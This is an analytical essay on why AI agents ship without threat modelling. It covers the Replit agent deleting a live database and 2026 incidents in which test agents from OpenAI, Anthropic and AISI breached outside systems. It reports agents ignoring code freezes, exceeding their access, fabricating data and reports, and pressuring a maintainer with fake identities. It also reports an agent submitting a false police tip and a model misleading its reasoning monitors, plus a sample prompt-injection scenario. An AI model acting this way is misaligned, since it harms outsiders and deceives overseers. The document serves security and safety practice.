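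Care in one part of the job did not carry over to another either. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Deciding whether to approve a command during a task is much quicker than deciding whether to threat model an agent before launch, so the survey is only indirect evidence about the decision to threat model. But it suggests that warning developers about incidents would achieve little by itself.

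Some teams that build agents know the danger and go ahead anyway. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations who build agents for software engineering. Some teams resisted safeguards that might reduce performance. One interviewee said that everyone knew it was dangerous, but "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed". The interviewees had seen serious failures, and one described an agent that spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a vulnerability and got around a restriction on broadcasting messages.

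Customers seem to influence whether developers use threat modelling. For *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features*, Hermann, Peldszus and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners about security in software generally, and 17 described using threat modelling, usually informally. Practitioners whose customers did not take security seriously were less likely to use it. Most customers asked for little security. Nineteen interviewees said that projects usually began without security requirements, and 22 agreed that security mattered less than functionality, including one developer who ranked the priorities as "functionality, performance, security".

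Seventeen participants used threat modelling, which shows that companies don't always ship first. The researchers recruited people who work on security features, so the share across the industry is probably lower. But many software companies evidently do threat modelling already, so we need to explain why they don't do it for agents.

### The economics of shipping first

Economists can explain this through incentives, without assuming that anyone is careless. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the security researcher Ross Anderson argued that security often fails because the people who could protect a system don't bear the losses when it fails. His best-known example is fraud at cash machines. American banks had to prove a customer wrong to reject a complaint, while British customers had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible. British banks grew careless and suffered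 waves of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had better results, because they had a reason to spend the money well.

Anderson also explained why software companies rush to release products. In many software markets, a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, and customers find it hard to switch, so the first company to win a large share can keep it for years. It can therefore be rational to release a flawed product now and fix it in a later version, even if customers would have preferred a safer product.

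In the model in *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006), the low cost of distributing patches also gives software companies a reason to release products earlier, with more bugs, and patch them afterwards. A car maker that discovers a fault has to repair every car, but a software company writes one patch and sends copies to all its customers at almost no extra cost. The incentive is stronger in larger markets, because the cost of writing the patch is spread over more sales.

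The argument only partly fits agents. A developer can correct an agent's instructions for every customer at once, but that does not recover a deleted database or a payment to a thief. The company would have a much stronger reason to look for problems before launch if it, rather than its customers or strangers, had to pay for that harm.

More recent work applies the same reasoning to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many harms from AI fall on third parties, and that a developer who delays a model for extra testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that when companies face almost no liability for their agents' failures, they will spend as little as they can get away with on checking the agents.

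### A four-week review

In a hypothetical example, a company is about to launch an agent and could first spend four weeks reviewing it. The delay would cost 80,000 in lost revenue and staff time. The review would reduce the chance of an incident that causes a loss of 2 million from 10% to 4%.

The review costs 80,000 and reduces the expected loss by 6% of 2 million, or 120,000. If one counts everyone's losses, the net gain is 40,000 and the review is worth doing. But suppose customers would bear half the loss and could not recover it. The review then saves the company only 60,000, so the company ships without it and is 20,000 better off.

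| Situation | Company's share of the avoided loss | Other gain | Cost of review | Net result of reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bears the whole loss | 120,000 | 0 | 80,000 | +40,000 |
| Bears half | 60,000 | 0 | 80,000 | −20,000 |
| Bears half, insurer offers a discount | 60,000 | 25,000 | 80,000 | +5,000 |
| Bears half, a sale depends on the review | 60,000 | 30,000 | 80,000 | +10,000 |

A discount of 25,000 on the company's insurance premium covers less than a third of the cost of the review, but it reverses the decision because it is larger than the gap of 20,000. A customer who refuses to buy an unreviewed agent has the same effect if the profit on that sale is more than 20,000, and the assumed profit in the table is 30,000. A law that made the company pay more than two-thirds of the loss would also reverse the decision, even without a discount or a lost sale.

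Another option is to shorten the review. If each week of delay costs 20,000, the company would be willing to do any review that reduced the risk as much and took less than three weeks. This may be the easiest change for an organisation to make on its own, and it fits the IBM developers' emphasis on engineering cost.

The example treats the company as one decision-maker, but the same problem can occur between its departments. A product team may bear the whole cost of a late launch, while legal handles the lawsuits and finance receives the insurance discount. If the team bears only a tenth of the loss from an incident, the review is worth 12,000 to it, and the discount adds nothing to that. The IBM developers who saw some risks as another team's responsibility were in roughly this position. An outside incentive will therefore work only if it reaches someone who can delay the launch.

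### When companies hold back

The incentive to ship first does not apply equally to everyone. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a company that decides how widely to deploy AI (α) and how much to spend on security (d). Its profit is:

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − (α/(α + d)) × λαθ − d

θ is how capable the AI is, μ is how well prepared the company is to use it, and λ is how costly a breach would be. The first two terms are the productivity gain minus the growing cost of reorganising work around AI. The third is the expected loss from a breach, its probability α/(α + d) multiplied by the damage λαθ. The last is the security spending.

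If the company chooses its security spending to maximise profit, and λθ is at least 1, the best level of deployment is θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ). For example, if μ, λ and θ are all 4, in arbitrary units, the best level is 1. If others bear half the damage, λ is in effect 2 for the company, and the best level for the company more than triples, to about 3.3.

In the model, better AI can also lead a company to deploy *less* of it when breaches are costly. With μ and λ still at 4 and the company bearing all the damage, raising θ from 1 to 4 lowers the best level of deployment from 2 to 1. This happens because Choi assumes that more capable AI comes with wider access to the company's systems, so a breach does more harm. Least privilege can break that link, which weakens or removes the effect.

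Some companies do hold back in this way. For *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies. At four of them, experimental agents could do more than anything the company had put into regular use. One company under safety regulation built a group of agents to help assess risks, but could not use it for safety-related work because nobody could supply the required documented limits on the system's behaviour. The economic account would predict this caution, since a regulated company cannot easily leave the cost of a failure to others.

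In the survey by Wu and colleagues, however, the 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved agent actions without close review more often than others did, for six of the seven types of action. High stakes for a company therefore don't guarantee care by the individual developer. The developer may not suffer the consequences of a failure even when the employer does, or may rely on other safeguards later in the process.

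### Where ignorance explains more

A company can make the same decision as in the four-week example for a different reason. Suppose it would bear the whole loss but wrongly believes that the chance of an incident is 5% and that a review would cut it to 2%. It expects the review to save 60,000 and cost 80,000, so it ships without one. To an outsider, it looks the same as the company that bears half the loss, but accurate information would change only the misinformed company's decision.

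Not knowing the threats matters most in small companies and teams new to the subject. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, tried three threat modelling methods on a small or medium-sized company's system, which used language models to read customers' emails and write market reports. Seven members of the company's development team read the results. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team would not have caught data leaks through cloud services without help. These were basic threats for a system that took in outside emails and attachments and handled customer data. Better incentives would not have helped the team much if it didn't know what to look for.

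The three methods also had gaps when the researchers checked them against OWASP's list of ten risks for applications that use language models. One, based on STRIDE, missed prompt injection. All three missed "excessive agency", which means giving a system more freedom to act than is safe, and is probably the most important risk for an agent. The researchers searched only for methods in established academic venues, so they did not test practitioners' methods such as MAESTRO. A team can find a suitable method, but a team that picks at random may get a threat model that looks complete and omits the main danger.

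Expertise is scarce even where people know the basic threats. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that typical developers lack the expertise to handle all the ways an agent can now be attacked. It recommends ready-made tools, such as secure environments that developers can add with a simple command, over more demands for "secure development". At IBM, ten developers had trouble assessing their agents' risks, often because they lacked realistic test cases or could not define a correct answer. These teams had already decided the work was worthwhile, so incentives can't explain their difficulty.

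Hype is harder to separate from incentives. Eight IBM developers said their teams were still arguing about what agents could realistically do, which makes even Shostack's first question, "What are we working on?", difficult to answer. Hype can also make a worthwhile review look too expensive. If excited managers believe each week of delay costs 35,000 when it really costs 20,000, a four-week review appears to cost 140,000 instead of 80,000. Because the review saves only 120,000, the company would ship without it even if it had to bear the whole loss. Hype may explain some of the pressure to approve AI that respondents reported in TrendAI's survey.

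When experienced teams in large companies, like those Lyu and colleagues interviewed, describe the danger accurately and ship anyway, the reason is probably incentives more than ignorance or missing expertise. The reverse is probably true of smaller companies and newcomers, whom the IBM study was not designed to reach. Nobody has measured how many organisations belong to each group.

The two problems can also make each other worse. Suppose the company that bears half the loss can get the 25,000 discount with a checklist that costs 10,000 and lowers the chance of an incident only from 10% to 9.5%. The checklist saves it 5,000 in expected losses, so with the discount it comes out 20,000 ahead, compared with 5,000 for the proper four-week review. The company will choose the checklist unless the insurer has the expertise to tell it from a proper review.

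## Replit's coding agent deletes a production database, July 2025

Replit's customers build and publish software by describing what they want to an AI agent, a practice known as vibe coding. In July 2025, the agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of the business community SaaStr, was building on the platform. Lemkin and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, both described the accident publicly, so readers can check whether threat modelling could have identified the problem before launch.

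### What happened

Lemkin posted about the project on X as it went along, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) sets out the posts in order. At first Lemkin loved the product. Lemkin ran up $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days, on top of a $25 monthly plan, and was "not even mad about it". Lemkin later complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and that it had misreported the result of a unit test, an automatic check on a small piece of code.

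Lemkin had also ordered a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing without permission, but it kept making changes. In a post of 18 July, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, Lemkin described returning to Replit on 17 July "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes". By the end of that day, the agent had deleted the live app's production database.

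The agent then sent Lemkin messages stating that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved version, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. This was wrong, and on 19 July Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked. Sources differ on who recovered the data. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit.

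Lemkin kept using the agent, and on 20 July it broke another freeze within seconds of the day's first conversation. The same day, Masad confirmed that the agent, while working in development, had deleted data from the production database. According to NDTV, he called this "unacceptable", offered Lemkin a refund and promised a postmortem.

### The agent's account of itself

Masad's statement confirms that the agent deleted live data. Most other details depend on Lemkin's posts and screenshots. According to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*, Lemkin did not publish the exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders can't tell which request came just before the deletion.

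The most famous details are the least reliable because they come from the agent's own messages, which described a "catastrophic error in judgment" and said that the agent had "panicked". SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* repeats this explanation and adds that the agent panicked after database queries came back empty. A language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it has any record of the cause, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback. A log of the commands it ran would be much better evidence. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the figures for the loss, data on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, also come from one of the agent's messages. They are probably about right, since SaaStr gave the same numbers after recovering its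 data.

The evidence that the agent tried to cover up the deletion is weaker than some coverage suggests. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that the agent tried to hide the deletion by fabricating reports and user data, but Lemkin was already complaining about fake data before the deletion. The false statement about the rollback came afterwards, but ignorance explains it at least as well as deceit. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Masad said the agent lacked access to the right internal documentation.

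Sources also disagree about Lemkin's best-known line, about telling the agent something eleven times in capital letters. The Register connects it to a database of 4,000 fictional people that the agent created, while SaaStr connects it to the freeze. The difference hardly matters for a threat model, because both instructions were only text in a conversation and nothing outside the model enforced them.

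### The threat model Lemkin or Replit could have made

Shostack's first question is what the team is working on. Here, Lemkin types requests into a chat, and the agent has tools to edit code, run commands and query a database. Replit also hosts the finished app for visitors and saves checkpoints, which are earlier versions that a rollback restores.

The most important arrow in this sketch runs from the agent to the database. Lemkin's app had a preview version for testing changes and a live version for visitors, and both used the same database. The agent's ordinary development access was therefore enough to destroy live records. SaaStr admits that it never imagined the two versions shared a database. This meant it had got the first question wrong, and that made the second very hard to answer.

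The assets on the list would be:

- the contact records, which have to stay complete, accurate and private;
- the code and the checkpoints;
- the passwords and keys that the app uses;
- the budget, since the agent's work costs money;
- reliable information about the state of the app, which Lemkin was getting mostly from the agent.

The agent could destroy data by accident with a single bad command. It might, for instance, take an empty query result as a sign that a table is broken, then delete the table to rebuild it. An attacker could also misuse the agent by getting text in front of the model. Suppose the app lets people edit their own entries, and someone writes in the "job title" field that any AI agent reading this should send the whole table to an outside address. The agent might obey when it reads the entry while fixing a display bug. Nobody has suggested that this happened to Lemkin,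 but such an attack is realistic. Adversa AI's *Replit Agent Security Risks*, a security company's 2026 profile of the product, warns that untrusted content from connected services and project files reaches the model. It adds that the agent can run commands in its development workspace without approval for each one.

The table sets out the main threats, with the changes that Replit announced after the accident in the last column.

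| Threat | Cause | Control | Replit's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes live data by mistake | Its development access reaches the live database | Separate databases, and no live credentials for the agent | Automatic separation |
| The agent changes code during a freeze | The freeze is only a request in a chat | A switch outside the model that removes the agent's write access | A planning-only mode, which does part of this |
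| Nobody can restore lost data | The agent can delete the backups, or nobody knows how to use them | Backups the agent can't reach, and a practice restore | One-click restore, and better documentation for the agent |
| The user relies on invented records or test results | The agent reports on its own work | Tests and record counts that run outside the agent | None that SaaStr lists |
| An outsider steals or destroys data with planted text | The agent reads untrusted text and has powerful tools | Separate databases, made-up test data and limits on outgoing connections | Separation, which protects only the live copy |

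The third question is what to do about each threat. The shared database should come first, because separating development from production eliminates the worst accident instead of making it rarer. Other threats might be acceptable for a while. For example, invented test results do little harm in a prototype that nobody uses, but they matter a great deal once the app holds real customers' details.

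The fourth question, whether the team did the job well, calls for a test. Lemkin could have filled a trial app with made-up contacts, published it, told the agent to delete the contacts table and looked at the live version. The contacts would have been gone, and a rollback would have restored them. The test would probably have taken an afternoon, and it would have shown him that the live version shared a database with the one the agent was working on, and that rollback worked, before any real data was at risk.

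### Which controls were new

Almost none of these controls needed new research. Separate databases, limited credentials and practice restores were standard in professional software development long before language models. Andrew Cornwall, a Forrester Research analyst quoted by TechTarget, said that organisations should enforce governance models "already familiar to professional developers" and never rely on AI guardrails alone. Even the planning-only mode is simple in principle, because the platform only has to withhold the agent's editing tools while the user discusses ideas with it.

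Replit already had a rollback feature when its agent deleted Lemkin's data. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start documentation described the rollback as covering database changes and affecting the "entire development environment". Lemkin's live data was in the development database, which may be why a feature meant for undoing development work restored it.

Getting a model to obey a freeze every time and report its own work accurately is an unsolved research problem. A team can still protect its data by applying least privilege and keeping the agent out of the live database. Planning mode is a less satisfactory solution for the freeze. SaaStr doubts that it truly enforces one, presumably because the agent can edit again as soon as the user leaves that mode.

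### What people knew before the accident

The right threats are easy to list after one of them has happened, so a fairer test is what people had written before July 2025.

On 15 May 2025, Replit published a blog post called "Replit: The Safest Place for Vibe Coding". According to a summary by Plushcap, a site that indexes company blogs, Replit was confining its agent at the operating-system level to stop it accidentally erasing key files. Replit also said in the post that it was introducing separate development and production databases. The company had therefore recognised the risk of accidental erasure by the agent, and announced the control that would have protected Lemkin's data, two months before the deletion.

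Replit's users had been asking for separate development and production databases since at least January 2025. One user wrote that launching an untested change on a live app could "destroy your db", in *Manage DEV STAGING AND PROD*, a thread on Replit's forum that began before the feature arrived. Another thread, *Best Practice for Managing Dev and Production Environments in a Live Game*, shows that Replit was already testing the separation with selected customers. It links to a post on X from 2 July, about two weeks before the accident.

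Meanwhile, Replit was making it easier for the agent to work with databases. Replit's release notes, *May 16, 2025* (2025), describe that week's release as "all about safety and security". One new feature let users ask the agent to set up a database and handle the details while they concentrated on the app. This is convenient for people who don't know how databases work, but they are also the least likely to ask whether the preview and the live app share a database.

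The other threats in the table were also well known. Language models were notorious for inventing things, and security researchers had been writing about prompt injection for years. A practice restore would have prepared Lemkin for an agent that deleted a database and then gave wrong advice about restoring it, even though few people would have predicted that sequence.

### Did Replit have a threat model?

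The public evidence doesn't show whether Replit had a threat model. Perhaps its staff had identified the risk to live data, and the company accepted it until the separate databases were ready. Or perhaps nobody had made one, and Replit was separating the databases because customers kept asking. Replit's launch announcement, excerpted by PulseAugur, says a single database made it "challenging to safely test and deploy updates", which would be a good reason to separate databases even without an agent. The kind of time pressure IBM's developers described could have played a part in either case.

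A dated threat model would settle the question, as would a record of who decided to leave existing apps on a shared database. The postmortem that Masad promised might have settled it too. Replit's follow-up post is mainly about new features, according to the summary in Plushcap's *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*.

If Replit did know about the risk, a release gate that kept the agent away from live apps until the separation was finished might have saved Lemkin's database. SaaStr is a clearer example than Replit of deploying before asking what could go wrong, because it put real records into a system without finding out where the system kept them.

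The bad publicity from the accident seems to have sped up Replit's work on the automatic separation but did not prompt it, since the feature was already in testing. Masad announced it within three days, after staff had worked through the weekend.

### How well the fix held

Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that the separation applied to all new apps at first, and developers moved changes into production themselves. By 2026, according to Replit's *Production databases*, the agent could not modify the production database directly. However, publishing an app also applies structural changes to its database, including deleted tables, so a user who publishes without checking the agent's changes could still lose live data.

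The separation also makes the product less convenient, and some users have tried to get around it. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a forum user calls it "a little annoying" for an app under active development and asks how to go back. Another user suggests connecting the live app to the development database, which would recreate the setup Lemkin had when the agent deleted his data. A similar setup may explain *Agent deleted data from a paying customer!*, in which a user complains that the agent deleted a customer's database twice. Someone who replied suspects that the user had a single database for development and production. Users in the first thread instead had an empty development database and were advised to copy the live data into it. This protects the live data from deletion, but it again gives the agent access to real people's details, which it might leak.

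In April 2026, lifeof_jer described a similar deletion outside Replit in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted a company's production database in nine seconds with a single request to Railway, the company's hosting provider. The request also deleted the backups stored with the database, so the company was worse protected than Lemkin, whose earlier versions survived.

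This is one customer's account, so it can't show how common such accidents are, and the "confession" in its title is no more reliable than the one Lemkin received. But the agent had access to live data and could also reach the backups. These causes match two rows of the table, and both were already familiar when Lemkin lost his database nine months earlier.

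## AI companies' test agents reach outside systems, July to October 2026

The organisations that build and test the most advanced models are a better guide than SaaStr to whether expertise helps, because SaaStr did not know which database held its live records. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests such models, disclosed that agents in their tests had acted against outside people or organisations.

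Most of these tests measured how well a model can attack computer systems. To find out the most a model can do, testers switch off the filters that normally block attacks. The agent then has a hard goal and few restraints, so everyone else's safety depends on the test environment containing it.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the models on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities, and they searched Hugging Face's live systems for the answers.

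OpenAI had assumed that the test environment was "highly isolated", but the isolation depended on software with a flaw that nobody knew about. OpenAI's later technical report lists the risks the isolation was designed to address, including uncontrolled outbound traffic and poor visibility of what models did on the network. OpenAI had therefore considered what could go wrong in general, but its description of the environment does not mention assessing this particular test or what the new prototype might do in it.

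OpenAI also had warnings. In May, agents in training runs reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym test, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

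These warnings are stronger grounds for criticising OpenAI than the unknown flaw is. Developers can't list an undiscovered flaw in a threat model, but they can consider what would happen if the isolation failed, and by 5 July OpenAI knew that it could fail. Two days were enough to close the known holes but probably not to reconsider the design. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

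Hugging Face suffered the most serious outside breach. The agents ran code on its production systems, obtained credentials and copied four private code repositories. In a wider investigation, OpenAI found that agents had also used login details that people had left exposed online. They got into four accounts on four other services during this incident, and a few more accounts in other tests. As of 28 July, OpenAI had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face breach, and it reports no effect on its own customers' data.

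OpenAI has since shut down the test, stopped training and running the prototype, and begun putting high-risk work behind two independent layers of network isolation. It also now expects staff who receive a serious alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the test kept running while people worked out what the alert meant.

### Tests that were supposed to be offline

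OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident, from January. The same outside partner, Irregular, built the tests involved in all four incidents.

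Anthropic wrote in its instructions that the agent had no internet access. The agent did have access because the two companies had misunderstood each other, and neither knew until the review. In one incident, the agent downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records. When Anthropic published its first account, it had contacted two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

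Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If the runs were independent and equally risky, someone who watched 1,000 of them would have had about a 4% chance of seeing a break-in. They were not independent, since four of the six were attempts at the same challenge. Even so, watching tests is a poor way to find such a rare failure. Trying to load a web page from inside the environment would have exposed the false assumption before the first run.

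Anthropic did have a threat model for its AI systems. In its April 2026 risk report, it considered the possibility that a model would use its access within an organisation to tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions. This is a serious danger, but it doesn't obviously include a test agent attacking outsiders' systems.

That same month, Anthropic began a company-wide security drive that moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges this work "missed" evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Few companies could assign so many skilled people to security, so the gap is strong evidence that expertise alone doesn't ensure that anyone examines the right system.

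Anthropic paused its cyber tests and then set conditions for restarting them. Outside testers who use its unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards must now commit to keeping tests offline by default and verifying this before each evaluation. They should also confirm that the task is solvable, tell the agent what is off limits and monitor it live. These conditions come close to a release gate for tests, although Anthropic doesn't specify who can block a test.

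### AISI leaves the internet on

AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose. Its *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the agents needed to download tools, and that a human attacker would have the internet too. AISI ran seven models on simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions in total against real people and organisations.

In the most serious incident, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. The agent also sent messages to other people, some carrying harmful files. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

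Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and the other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. The 17 actions occurred in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about one in five. That rate probably overstates how often the model would do this from a fresh start, because some agents found and reused accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left behind. AISI had also misconfigured the task in some runs, so the agent had no apparent way to solve it within the rules.

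AISI's account most clearly describes an earlier decision to accept the risk. AISI had judged internet access acceptable for previous generations of models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. A threat model can therefore go out of date even if the tools and permissions stay the same. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it knew how to limit access.

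It also had a public warning from OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, and the first of the 19 actions came on 25 July. Four days was little time to review a testing programme but enough to pause one, and Anthropic had stopped all its own cyber tests on 23 July.

AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI now requires a reason for granting internet access and is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. AISI has also searched about 40,000 old test transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

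AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it was unclear whether models with safety training needed that instruction. Clearer instructions might have helped, but how much probably depends on the model. Anthropic re-ran parts of the Irregular incidents with altered evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack, whereas Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. A tester who doesn't yet know how a new model will respond should rely on network limits rather than instructions.

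### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports the next failure. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, a model it sells to businesses and developers, make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The agent wrote a false eyewitness account and submitted it through the tip form.

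Anthropic had told the agent what not to do. According to AFP's report, quoted in Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026), the prohibited actions included logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything "destructive". So Anthropic had given some thought to what could go wrong, but BagheeraAltered (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s AI filed a fake murder tip with Philadelphia police*, a security newsletter, that the list didn't rule out submitting forms.

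This was probably the easiest of the failures to foresee. Live web pages have forms, and people read what is submitted through them. A list of banned actions works only if its writer thinks of every harmful action and the agent interprets each ban correctly. It would have been safer to let the agent read pages but block it from sending anything.

The tip was one of several cases, which Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups into four kinds. The other kinds include running commands on a server and getting around restrictions on data. Some cases involved websites of federal, state and local government agencies. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) describes a separate case in which an agent submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before that step.

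A summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), adds that the cases Anthropic described in detail arose during ordinary work such as web searches, scientific analysis and data collection. In most of them, the agent couldn't finish a task as instructed and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic thinks clearer limits on targets and permitted actions might have prevented some of these cases. It has switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its security and monitoring measures are in place.

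Southern (2026) also reports the suspension in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The suspension goes further than Anthropic's response in the summer, which concentrated on cyber tests and high-risk training. The false tip came before those summer measures, so it doesn't show that they failed. Hacking tests were counted as dangerous and web browsing tests as routine, but the tip shows that a test's subject was a poor guide to whether its agent could affect outsiders.

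### Who noticed, and when

| Test | Action against outsiders began | Tester noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym (Hugging Face breach) | 11 July | 19 July | 8 days |
| Anthropic and Irregular, first three incidents | April | 24 July | About 3 months |
| Anthropic and Irregular, fourth incident | January | August | About 7 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |
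| Anthropic's web tasks (false tip) | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alert. OpenAI didn't connect its alert to the intrusion until 20 July.

The Philadelphia police didn't notice either. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that neither they nor Anthropic knew about the tip until the company found it in its test logs. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). BagheeraAltered reports that the police called the nine days between discovery and notification unacceptable. But Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip, so faster notification would have removed only a small part of the 81-day delay.

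Limited monitoring helps explain such delays. Anthropic admits that before the summer's incidents it watched some high-risk tests live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. By September, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, had agreed to investigate the four Irregular incidents for an initial eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information.

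Anthropic has since added more monitoring. In its own tests, live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the Irregular incidents. But new monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model kept writing that everything around it was simulated and the monitors treated this as true.

These cases show that expert organisations can also give an agent access before working out what it might do to outsiders. They don't show that experts are more careless than others, because these organisations run unusually dangerous tests and published failures that an ordinary company might never have found. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts, and most companies don't have the records or staff to do anything similar.

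### Why a release gate could miss a test

Release gates apply when a system goes live, which happens after safety testing. The clearest example is OpenAI's prototype, which the company never intended to release. A check tied to public release would never have applied to it, however strict.

The companies' published statements suggest that they held tests to a different standard, though they have not published all their internal rules and other checks may have applied. Anthropic observes that a test containing only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk", and concludes that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system its models run in. AISI will now treat internet access as something to justify "rather than a default", which implies that nobody previously had to justify it each time.

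It made no difference to Hugging Face or the Philadelphia police that the agent was in a test. It makes more sense to require a review when an agent first gets credentials or a connection to live systems, whether or not its developers call the work a test. This rule would also cover the pilots that EMA found companies had abandoned without removing their production access.

The incentives Anderson describes explain part of the problem. Outsiders bore much of the risk, while tighter controls would have slowed the testers' own research. After the breach, OpenAI accepted strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". But AISI, which has no product to sell, made a similar mistake. An out-of-date judgement about what models would do explains that mistake better than commercial pressure does. Making testers pay for the harm they cause might therefore not be enough without a rule about when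 to repeat the assessment.

### Low impact and realistic tests

The organisations stress that little harm resulted. Anthropic describes the cases in its October report as having "minimal real-world impact" and as much less serious than the earlier break-ins. That seems right, but luck played a part. The police department's email system sent the notification of the false tip to spam, and a careful maintainer rejected the malicious code in AISI's test. AISI writes that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow. No investigator acted on the tip, but the police still had reason to object, since they had to remind people that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

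Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record still expects the breach to raise questions about liability, which insurers will also have to answer.

The testers' better argument is that realistic tests are valuable. OpenAI removes safeguards because it needs to know what a model can do before deciding how to protect the public from it. It later found that with ChatGPT's normal set-up, the tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold. A test with every safeguard on would therefore have revealed much less about the underlying model. AISI similarly says it exists to uncover such behaviour. Irregular, quoted in Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, sees the findings as further proof of "the need for rigorous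 testing".

This is a good reason to run the tests, but not to run them without first asking who else could get hurt. Measuring a model's full ability may require removing its filters, but seldom requires full internet access. Anthropic has resumed its cyber tests with no internet access by default, and AISI expects narrower access to preserve the realism it needs. For web tasks, testers can use copies of real pages if the agent can't leave them. BagheeraAltered reports that Anthropic's review found cases where an unreleased model had moved from practice government forms to the live ones.

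## Microsoft makes threat modelling compulsory, 2002 to 2026

Microsoft is the best-known example of a company that shipped software first and later required its developers to look for threats before release. By early 2000, it already had a threat modelling method and a team of security specialists, but no company-wide rule required product teams to use either.

### A method without a rule

STRIDE dates from 1999, when Microsoft employees Praerit Garg and Loren Kohnfelder wrote an internal document called "The threats to our products". *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) describes this document as the company's first written threat modelling method.

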